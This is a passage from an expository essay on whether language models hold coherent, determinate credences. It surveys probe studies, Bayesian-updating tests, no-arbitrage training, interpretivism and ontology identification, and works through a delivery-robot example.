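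Dies and colleagues fitted probes with three outputs (true, false and neither) to single statements and to conditionals of the form "Given x, P". They covered 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and three subjects. At most 0.21% of the pairs of claims had exactly coherent values, but the corrections needed to make them coherent were typically small. The median correction per value was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the definitions of words. They argue that coherence is therefore a matter of degree, and that probability theory remains useful as a standard for measuring how far a model departs from it.

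These corrections don't show that the values nearly obey conditioning, though. In the logic the researchers use, "given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. When the robot arrives at its building, "given that the power is out, the lift is stopped" is true with probability 0.16, false with probability 0.04 and neither with probability 0.80. Conditioning requires a credence of 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, but the main measure uses 0.16. Dividing by 0.20 would also magnify small errors. If the probe returned 0.11 instead of 0.16, the conditional credence would drop from 0.80 to 0.55.

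The probes also learned from labels that already followed this logic, so a probe that reproduced the labels well would return nearly coherent values even if the model had no graded credences.

A separate behavioural test gives some reason to think the values reflect more than the labels. The researchers paired beliefs with similar probe values but different stability, then argued with the model about each. The less stable belief changed more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in that direction in only 11.

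### Updating on what the prompt says

Credences can be coherent at each moment and still change in the wrong way. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating with token probabilities in base models, which have learned only to predict text. In one example, the prompt is about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers compared the odds of "William Shakespeare" against "Jane Austen" with and without an earlier sentence, "I prefer reading social observers". For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

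$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the model's odds moved. The right side is how far they should have moved, calculated from the probability the model gives the evidence sentence after each author's name. The test therefore checks whether the model's own probabilities are consistent when the evidence comes before the name and when it comes after.

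Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. This correlation rose with model size in nearly every case, and it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

All the models changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence. The slope of actual against required change, which should be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models for which Imran and colleagues list it. At those slopes, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would multiply them by only 1.5 to 1.95, raising a credence of 0.50 to between 0.60 and 0.66 instead of 0.80. The wording may explain part of this, because the slope was lower when the evidence sentence was improbable text. The researchers did not test untrained networks for comparison, and none of the models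 had more than 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

On other tasks, models make the opposite error. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models that choose experiments overreact to new data and seem to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step. One check used in the paper relies on the fact that a coherent agent's current credence equals the average credence it expects to have after seeing new evidence. For example, before the robot sees the entrance hall, its credence that the lift is stopped is 0.24. It expects a dark hall with probability 0.20, which would raise the credence to 0.80, and a lit one with probability 0.80, which would lower it to 0.10. The average is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24, which matches its current credence.

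*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests whether token probabilities are coherent in multiple-choice questions. A model answers the same question repeatedly while reading its own earlier answers. A coherent agent's probabilities would stay the same on average, but the model's probabilities drift in the early rounds.

How well a model updates also depends on how researchers ask and whether the model can reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning fail to update accurately in a game of twenty questions and in a simulated protein experiment. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) finds that GPT-4o and another language model state nearly correct credences in a short story problem, but that those credences shift with the order of the questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that in the early rounds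 of strategic games, models' internal estimates update much more correctly than their stated ones, and that updating gets worse as the games go on.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. With some, the model's updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often worked better on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues infer that those probabilities do not describe the world accurately.

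Weak updating of the kind that Imran and colleagues found could be compensating for exaggerated likelihoods, although they didn't test this. Suppose a robot has two photographs of the same dark hall, and a dark hall favours a stopped lift by 4 to 1. If the robot wrongly treats the photographs as independent, exact calculation from even odds gives 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94. If it also always shifts its log odds half as far as exact calculation requires, it reaches the correct odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.80.

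### What a failed test refutes

These failures could mean that the models have no credences, that their credences are imperfect, or that researchers are measuring them badly. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* favours the view that language models attach numbers to phrasings instead of propositions. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had predicted on similar grounds that bookmakers could exploit language models, because the models fail to recognise when two sentences are equivalent. Dies and colleagues treat incoherence as a matter of degree. Li and colleagues attribute part of it to how the probabilities are read out, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that a model's answers may not correspond to beliefs.

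If the incoherence comes from the readout, some other readout of the same model should be coherent and predict what the model does. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) tests whether a readout predicts behavior by comparing models' stated probabilities with their choices in medical diagnosis. It sets out conditions under which the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind the choices. A simple case would be a model that says a disease is more likely in one patient than in another but treats only the second, even though the stakes are the same for both.

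People's credences are incoherent, but few would conclude that people have none. If a model's credences are likewise imperfect, its errors should be small and should shrink when it has more time to reason. If it has no credences, its answers should change with the wording of the question, and no single set of numbers should predict them across different questions.

The evidence differs between models. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were on average within 0.002 of a proper distribution, and presumably within a few hundredths even after the most disruptive remarks, so treating them as credences about the next day's return introduces little error. However, adding more events can only increase the measured loss, so the figure applies to those 14 events and not to the model's beliefs in general. Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs,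 while its stated numbers leaned toward accepting both. These results don't identify a single credence that both readouts measure.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that incoherence isn't a fault in a base model, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A false belief is defective, but a base model's internal states only have to help predict text, and a false picture of the world might do that better. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that predicts it well should contradict itself too.

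Training a model to be truthful changes this, in their view, because truth becomes part of what its internal states are for. The norm of coherence then follows from an argument by James Joyce (1998) that doesn't involve betting. We can measure an agent's inaccuracy by the squared distance between its credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p have an inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether p is true or false, while the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every possible world, so an agent that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

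Human raters may reward what they believe instead of what is true, and Hofweber and colleagues leave open how direct the connection with truth must be.

They also propose a definition of credence. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the token probabilities of every way of assenting and every way of dissenting, and take

$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent} + \text{dissent}}$$

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately don't require credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so a model can have credences by their definition and still be irrational. If only "yes" and "no" are counted, the definition is nearly the same as the token readout that Li and colleagues used. By this definition, Qwen3.8-27B has incoherent credences about the labels, and the incoherence isn't a fault in the readout. But the definition gives any model that can answer yes or no a credence in every claim, so it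 can't help decide whether the number functions as a credence. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition fails for a model that lies.

Some think that norms for updating don't yet apply to language models, because a model without perception has no evidence, and retraining or editing changes its beliefs from outside. This seems too strict for an agent that reads camera images or the results of its own tests. The base models that Imran and colleagues tested don't violate these norms on this view, but their probabilities still don't fit any single distribution, so they are no easier to interpret as credences over worlds.

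### Training against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training can produce incoherence even in a perfect predictor. Suppose two authors each wrote half of a body of text, and one says the lift is safe while the other says it isn't. The first author wrote 60% of the formal passages and 40% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor gives "the lift is safe" a probability of 0.60 in a formal context and 0.40 in an informal one. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket that pays 1 if the lift is safe for 0.60 in a formal context, buy the ticket back for 0.40 in an informal one, and gain 0.20 whether or not the lift is safe. A larger model or more data wouldn't help, because both numbers correctly predict the text, but they are wrong as credences about the lift because a user's choice of style is no evidence of whether it is safe.

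His remedy is to add to the training a trader that looks for profitable bets against the model, and to penalise the model by the trader's profit. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so he limits traders to bets on a few related claims at once, much as *Logical Induction* limits the computing time of its traders. A trader limited in this way can miss bets that the model is certain to lose. Suppose three lifts, A, B and C, are each either running or stopped, and a model is certain that A and B are in different states, that B and C are, and that A and C are. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a trader who bets on only two finds no guaranteed profit. But two of the three lifts must be in the same state, so the three claims can't all be true, and a trader who sells the model tickets on all three collects 3 and pays out at most 2.

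Dragonevskiy tested the idea on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, bets on negations and on different formats of the same question earned up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against the trader cut the losses on negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration (stated probabilities that don't match how often the claims are true) prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. The training did not reduce factual errors. The largest model had near-zero losses but was also almost completely confident on most questions, and a model can avoid Dutch books that way while being certain of many false claims.

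## Whether a network's beliefs have determinate content

For a language model's probabilities to represent its beliefs, each must be a credence in a particular proposition, and even perfect coherence would not guarantee this. Some philosophers doubt that a distributed network contains anything that could be such a credence. Others think several incompatible sets of beliefs could describe the same network equally well. A network may also draw different distinctions from ours, in which case it might have no credence in the propositions we ask about.

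### Beliefs as separate causes

Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate causes. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we normally assume there is a fact about which one did. We also assume that people can lose beliefs one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity: beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions.

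Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It also judged some new propositions correctly, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many of their weights, and no part of the second one stood for the extra proposition. Since each weight helps to store many propositions and many weights contribute to every answer, Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have fur played a role in a particular answer. They add that networks storing this belief may have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe.

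Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this, beliefs don't exist, and neither does phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning released. Their argument applies only to networks proposed as theories of psychology, not to those that implement a more abstract scheme. They concede that a hidden, functionally discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to find one.

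Researchers have since found candidates. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model gains a basic kind of understanding when it forms features as directions in the space of its activations. Directions can be distributed and separable at once. Suppose two units carry the robot's credences that the lift is stopped (0.80) and that the customer is at home (0.75) along the perpendicular directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6):

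$$a = 0.80\,d_1 + 0.75\,d_2 = (1.08,\ 0.19)$$

The dot product of a with d₁ recovers the first credence, 0.80, and the dot product with d₂ recovers the second, 0.75. If the first credence falls to 0.20, the activations become (0.72, −0.29). Both units have changed, but the second readout is still 0.75.

Ramsey and colleagues considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation, but objected that these patterns are fleeting, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. But the same arithmetic works for weights. Suppose a network stores answers in two weights, with 1 for true and −1 for false, and the input patterns d₁ and d₂ represent the questions about dogs' fur and fish's legs. The weights d₁ − d₂ = (−0.2, 1.4) give 1 for the first question and −1 for the second. Adding d₂ back deletes the belief about fish, changing both weights but leaving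 the answer about dogs at 1. When the network answers the question about dogs, the stored item about fish contributes exactly zero. So it is clear which item was active, even though both are stored in each weight.

Four hidden units have room for only four perpendicular directions, so the original networks probably couldn't keep 16 propositions apart like this. A large language model has thousands of dimensions and room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1 instead of 0, lowering one credence by 0.6 lowers the other readout by 0.06.

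A critic could say that these separate items exist only in the algebra, because the weights (−0.2, 1.4) are also the sum of infinitely many other pairs. The input patterns that the rest of the network actually supplies single out one pair, and researchers have to discover those patterns. A similar dispute followed the original paper. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel presented a network as a counterexample, and William Ramsey replied that the network's causally discrete features were not truly distributed.

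A better test of separability is to change one credence and see what happens to the others. It would be too strict to require that nothing else changes. If the two lifts share a fuse, a robot that becomes less confident that the first is running should also become less confident about the second. Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning gives the right amount. If the credence in p changes to c, and nothing else has been learned, the credence in any other proposition q should become

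$$Cr_{new}(q) = c\,Cr(q \mid p) + (1-c)\,Cr(q \mid \text{not } p)$$

A network's belief in p is separable to the extent that, when researchers change it, the other credences follow this rule. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome fell short because too few related credences changed with it. In Clouseau's case, researchers would also have to trace which of his two beliefs the calculation used, because removing either one might leave his conclusion in place.

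The robot's table of eight worlds passes this test without having a separate part for each belief. Its belief that the lift is stopped is spread over four rows, and the same rows also carry its beliefs about the power and the customer. Yet we can tell that its belief about the lift sent it to the locker, because in the dark hall riding up is worth at most 2 whatever the robot thinks about the customer, but would be worth 8 if the robot were certain that the lift was running. Requiring beliefs to be separate parts would imply that the standard agent of decision theory has no beliefs.

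Some evidence suggests that language models separate propositions in this way. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) could decode "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers explains that this was possible because the vectors for a name and its attribute take similar values in a "binding subspace". But propositions like this one concern text that the model has just read, so decoding them is weaker evidence about long-standing beliefs, which were the original target.

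### Models that are only partly true

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that ideal reasoning shouldn't consist of assigning credences to propositions that are either true or false. "There is a grocery shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but false if taken precisely. If a refrigerator contains only an aubergine, "There is water in the refrigerator" is true in a sense, because aubergines contain water, but not in the sense a thirsty person would mean.

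Ngo mainly argues that most knowledge takes the form of models, structures that describe some part of the world. People know how liquids flow, or what their friends are like, in far more detail than they can put into sentences. Reasoning from sentences taken out of a model one at a time can also lead to false conclusions. It is nearly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, but together these imply that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo would keep exact statements inside the model and judge the model as a whole by how close it is to the truth. He mentions neural networks as models that hold a lot of knowledge in a form that is hard to translate, since a weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that anything in the world has the value 0.3. He thinks Bayesian reasoning suits the special case in which we already have all the relevant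 hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true.

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, agreed that large models matter more than single sentences but thought that degrees of truth were a step in the wrong direction. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away and it is actually 530, the error is a distance of 30 metres, not an amount of falsehood. A word like "large" has several interpretations, and listeners use context to work out which one the speaker means. In his view, a proposition has a meaning and a probability only inside a probabilistic model, so a Bayesian can accept most of what Ngo says about models. The model's variables needn't correspond to anything outside it. A program built to assume that its world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could update on images from a webcam without any of its variables representing the room.

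Ngo replied with the case of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Does this include people whose descendants have engineered themselves into another species, or who have uploaded their minds to computers? The friend has never considered these possibilities, so nothing in the friend's brain decides whether the prediction covers them. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of the sentence as a latent variable that stays uncertain even when every physical fact is known. The temperature of a gas behaves this way in a standard model, which treats the particles' velocities as random draws with a variance proportional to the temperature T. Someone who measured all N velocities exactly would still be uncertain about T, with a relative error of about

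$$\frac{\sigma_T}{T} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}$$

For a hundred particles this is 8%, and the gas contains nothing else to measure.

Abram Demski defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction, though not as exactly correct. His argument concerns agents that can think about whether their own beliefs are true, and so can form the sentence "this sentence is false". If the sentence has truth value v, its claim to be false has the value 1 − v, so v = 1 − v and v must be 1/2. A third truth value isn't enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" would have no consistent value. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 solves the problem, provided that truth values change continuously. (Logical induction requires traders' orders to change continuously for the same reason.) The drawback is that no sentence can express the claim that another is exactly true. But Demski also thinks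 that sentences whose meaning depends on context could in principle be translated into a language where meaning doesn't depend on context, which is closer to Wentworth's position than to Ngo's.

Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds avoids part of Ngo's objection, because a proposition then doesn't have to correspond to a sentence. Chalmers points out that a mouse's map-like representation of places still has content, which a set of possible worlds can specify. A partly true model can also be turned into a wholly true proposition by stating a tolerance. For example, the Earth is only roughly a sphere, but every point on its surface is within 0.5% of the average distance from its centre, and that claim is true in some worlds and false in others.

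Researchers would have to infer a network's tolerances from which errors it treats as harmless, and these may vary with the task. A robot might treat "the lift takes 30 seconds" as accurate to within ten seconds when it delivers books and to within two when it delivers ice cream. The content of its belief is then slightly vague, but the robot can still have useful credences about the lift.

### Several interpretations of one agent

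Donald Davidson held that people's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of their behaviour, including what they say. Daniel Dennett defended a related view, on which a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Views of this kind, called interpretivism, suit neural networks well because they don't require beliefs to be identifiable parts of the network. But different sets of beliefs and desires can predict the same behaviour, which is why we could redescribe the robot as having a credence of 0.5 that the lift is running and still predict every choice.

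*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges thought logging with an argument by Willard Van Orman Quine that Davidson developed. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, including the constraint that the agent is ideally rational. A log of a network's beliefs would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

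Watching the agent learn doesn't always help. Suppose the robot in the dark hall hears a faint hum, which is four times as likely if the lift is running as if it is stopped. The ordinary interpretation gives the robot the same utilities in every world, and the alternative again multiplies them by 0.4 when the lift is running and by 1.6 when it is stopped.

| | Credence that the lift is running, before the hum | After the hum | Relative weight of "running" and "stopped" in the choice |
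|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpretation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 to 4, then 1 to 1 |
| Alternative interpretation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 to 4, then 1 to 1 |

Both interpretations obey conditioning and predict the same choices before and after the evidence.

Chalmers follows Lewis, whose interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person, not just behaviour. For a network, these facts include every weight and activation. Most theories of mental content rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. Chalmers notes that the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the use principle often leaves content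 indeterminate, so many theories combine the two.

The information principle separates the two interpretations of the robot. If the network was in this internal state in many dark halls during training, and the lift was running in 20% of them, the state carries the information that the lift runs with probability 0.20. However, this assumes that the network's credences were accurate in training, much as Davidson assumed that the people he interpreted were mostly right. Researchers can limit the assumption to training by fitting the readout on training buildings and then keeping it fixed. In a new building where an emergency generator runs the lift in 90% of power cuts, the readout would still give 0.20, which would count as a mistaken credence.

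The network must also represent its beliefs and goals separately. One group of activations should respond to evidence about the lift but not to a change in the locker's value, and another should do the reverse. If the network stores only the products of credence and utility, there may be no fact about which part is the credence.

Many philosophers accept externalism, the view that a mental state's content depends partly on the thinker's environment. On this view, two identical robots in identical halls, one in Leeds and one in York, can have identical activations but credences about different lifts, so the activations alone wouldn't determine which lift each robot has in mind. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or logging only "narrow" content, which depends on internal states alone. For both robots, the narrow content might be "the lift in this building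 is stopped".

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that current probes can identify even what kind of attitude an internal state represents. They distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A robot carrying urgently needed medicine might plan as if the lift had stopped, because the stairs are slower but safe, without becoming more confident that the lift had stopped. An internal state that represents acceptance could meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards for belief. According to Friedman and Duede, changing the circumstances reveals the difference, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the stakes.

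They also raise the possibility that beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. A probe trained on labelled sentences would miss this as well. They conclude that researchers must first study behaviour across many settings and use internal evidence alongside it. This is compatible with Chalmers's approach, since researchers could run the same probe while varying the stakes and the evidence separately. If a decoded value rose whenever a delivery became more urgent, it would probably not be a credence.

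Other critics complain that a log of beliefs would leave out too much of the mechanism. Suppose one network has stored "the robot can reach the sixth floor by the lift or the stairs" as a single item, while another has stored only that the stairs are open and works out the longer claim when asked. A log of everything the networks were disposed to accept would have the same entry for both. But if they then learned that the stairs had closed, the second network would revise its answer at once, while the first might keep repeating the old one. Chalmers's proposal to log reasons and mechanisms as well as attitudes would record the difference, but the log would then rely on the kind of detailed circuit description that these critics already prefer.

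Internal evidence can thus rule out many interpretations that fit the behaviour, though more than one may remain. The choice between them hardly matters if they all put the robot's credence between 0.19 and 0.21, but it matters a great deal if they differ on whether the robot has a belief or only a goal.

### Worlds that the network doesn't separate

We chose the eight worlds in the robot's table. A trained network's distinctions between worlds depend on its training and may not match ours.

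Suppose that a lift can be available, broken, or reserved for someone who is moving house, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The robot should use the locker in both of the last two cases, so a network trained only on deliveries has no reason to separate them. It may have a credence of 0.20 in "available" and 0.80 in "unavailable", and nothing more specific. Asking for its credence that the lift is broken then has no single correct answer. Let each C be a group of worlds that the network treats as one, and let P(C) be its credence in that group. For any proposition p, its credences imply only that

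$$\sum_{C \subseteq p} P(C) \;\le\; Cr(p) \;\le\; \sum_{C \cap p \neq \emptyset} P(C)$$

The left side counts the groups that lie wholly inside p, and the right side counts every group that overlaps p. For "the lift is broken", the limits are 0 and 0.80.

A probe could easily hide this gap. If researchers labelled buildings in which five lifts were broken for every three that were reserved, a well-fitted probe would output 0.80 × 5/8 = 0.50. This would be right on average, but the 5/8 would come from the researchers' labels. They could test the probe by parking a removal van outside. An agent that distinguished the two possibilities would become more confident that the lift was reserved and less confident that it was broken. If the probe's output didn't change, the network would probably have no credence about breakdowns.

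The problem becomes practical when the agent or its task changes. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described what he called an ontological crisis: an agent with goals defined over the states of one model adopts a better model, where those states may no longer exist. He suggested looking for a translation between the two models under which they behave as similarly as possible, and using it to carry the goals across. If φ(s | t) is the probability that the new state t corresponds to the old state s, the translated utility is

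$$U_{new}(t) = \sum_{s} \varphi(s \mid t)\,U_{old}(s)$$

The robot can easily give "broken" and "reserved" the utility it assigned to "unavailable", since both correspond to that old state. Transferring utilities is harder when the old states have no counterpart among the new ones. For example, an agent with the goal of preserving phlogiston would have no obvious way to pursue that goal after learning modern chemistry.

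Researchers face the same difficulty from outside when they look inside a learned model for whatever corresponds to the things they care about. This is the ontology identification problem. A standard example is a machine designed to produce diamonds. Its designers define diamonds as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, but the physics it learns may contain nothing that matches an atom. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in 2021 why it is risky to train a translator to report what a model represents. A translator that instead reports what a human observer would believe gives the same answers in every case where the human is right. Only cases that people can't check would reveal the difference.

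A network can also hold the information we want but organise it around other concepts. Friedman and Duede give the example of the Othello network, where researchers got very different results when they probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Let m be 1 if a square holds a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 if it holds an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of the piece is

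$$\text{colour} = m\,t$$

If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can recover either one but not the colour, because no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A researcher who looked only for colours might conclude that the network didn't represent the position.

The mismatch may be smaller in models with broad training. People write different things about broken lifts than about reserved ones, so a language model must distinguish the two cases to predict text well. Wentworth has also conjectured that many different learning systems will converge on the same high-level concepts, because these summarise the information that is relevant far away from an object. But a network trained on human text may still not represent the same possible worlds as we do. Different hidden processes can generate exactly the same tokens, and a network may draw distinctions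 for which we have no words. Chalmers accepts that a log might need new notation for such propositions and could express them only imperfectly.

### Confidence in a claim and claims about confidence

Being 80% confident that the lift is stopped differs from believing that it is 80% likely to be stopped. In the first case, 80% is the strength of the attitude, and the proposition is only about the lift. In the second, 80% is part of the proposition, which the agent can believe firmly, doubt or reject. A child can be less confident that a frozen pond will hold her than that a field will, and so cross the pond more carefully, without having a concept of probability.

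Two robots can be equally confident that the lift is stopped and have different beliefs about how likely lifts are to stop. One is certain that this lift stops in 80% of power cuts. The other thinks it equally probable that the lift stops in 60% of them or in all of them. Each has a credence of 0.80 that the lift has stopped in tonight's power cut. Now both learn what happened in the previous one:

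| | Credence that the lift is stopped tonight | If it stopped last time | If it kept running last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the rate is 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unsure between 60% and 100% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Only the first robot believes that the lift stops in 80% of power cuts. A single number for each robot's confidence tonight would leave out this difference.

The distinction between the strength of a belief and a belief about likelihood affects what researchers should look for in a network. The strength of a belief would be a graded quantity that determines how much a proposition influences the network's choices, including in tasks that never mention probability. The value of 0.80 along the direction d₁ would be an example if the rest of the network used it this way. A belief about likelihood would instead need a representation of "80% likely" and a link between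 it and the proposition. The network could use that representation without being 80% confident in the proposition itself. For example, a language model that reads "the porter says the lift is 80% likely to be stopped, but he is always wrong" has to represent the porter's claim while having a different credence of its own.

Chalmers suggests that researchers might extend causal tracing to probabilities by studying sentences such as "It is 50% likely that ...". This would probably find what the model needs to make a claim about likelihood, which may differ from its own degree of confidence. He also mentions that a feature in a sparse autoencoder might encode a model's uncertainty. Such a feature would have to be tied to a particular proposition to record a credence, because a general signal of doubt doesn't indicate what the doubt is about.

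Not all philosophers accept the distinction. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that to have a credence of 0.8 is to fully believe a content made up of probability distributions instead of worlds. Even on her view, a judgement about tonight's lift differs from a belief about how often it stops, and a simple experiment could tell them apart in a network. If the robot sees the lift running, its credence that the lift is stopped should fall to 0, while its belief that the lift stops in 80% of power cuts should hardly change. Activations that encode the credence should therefore change much more than those that encode the belief about frequency.
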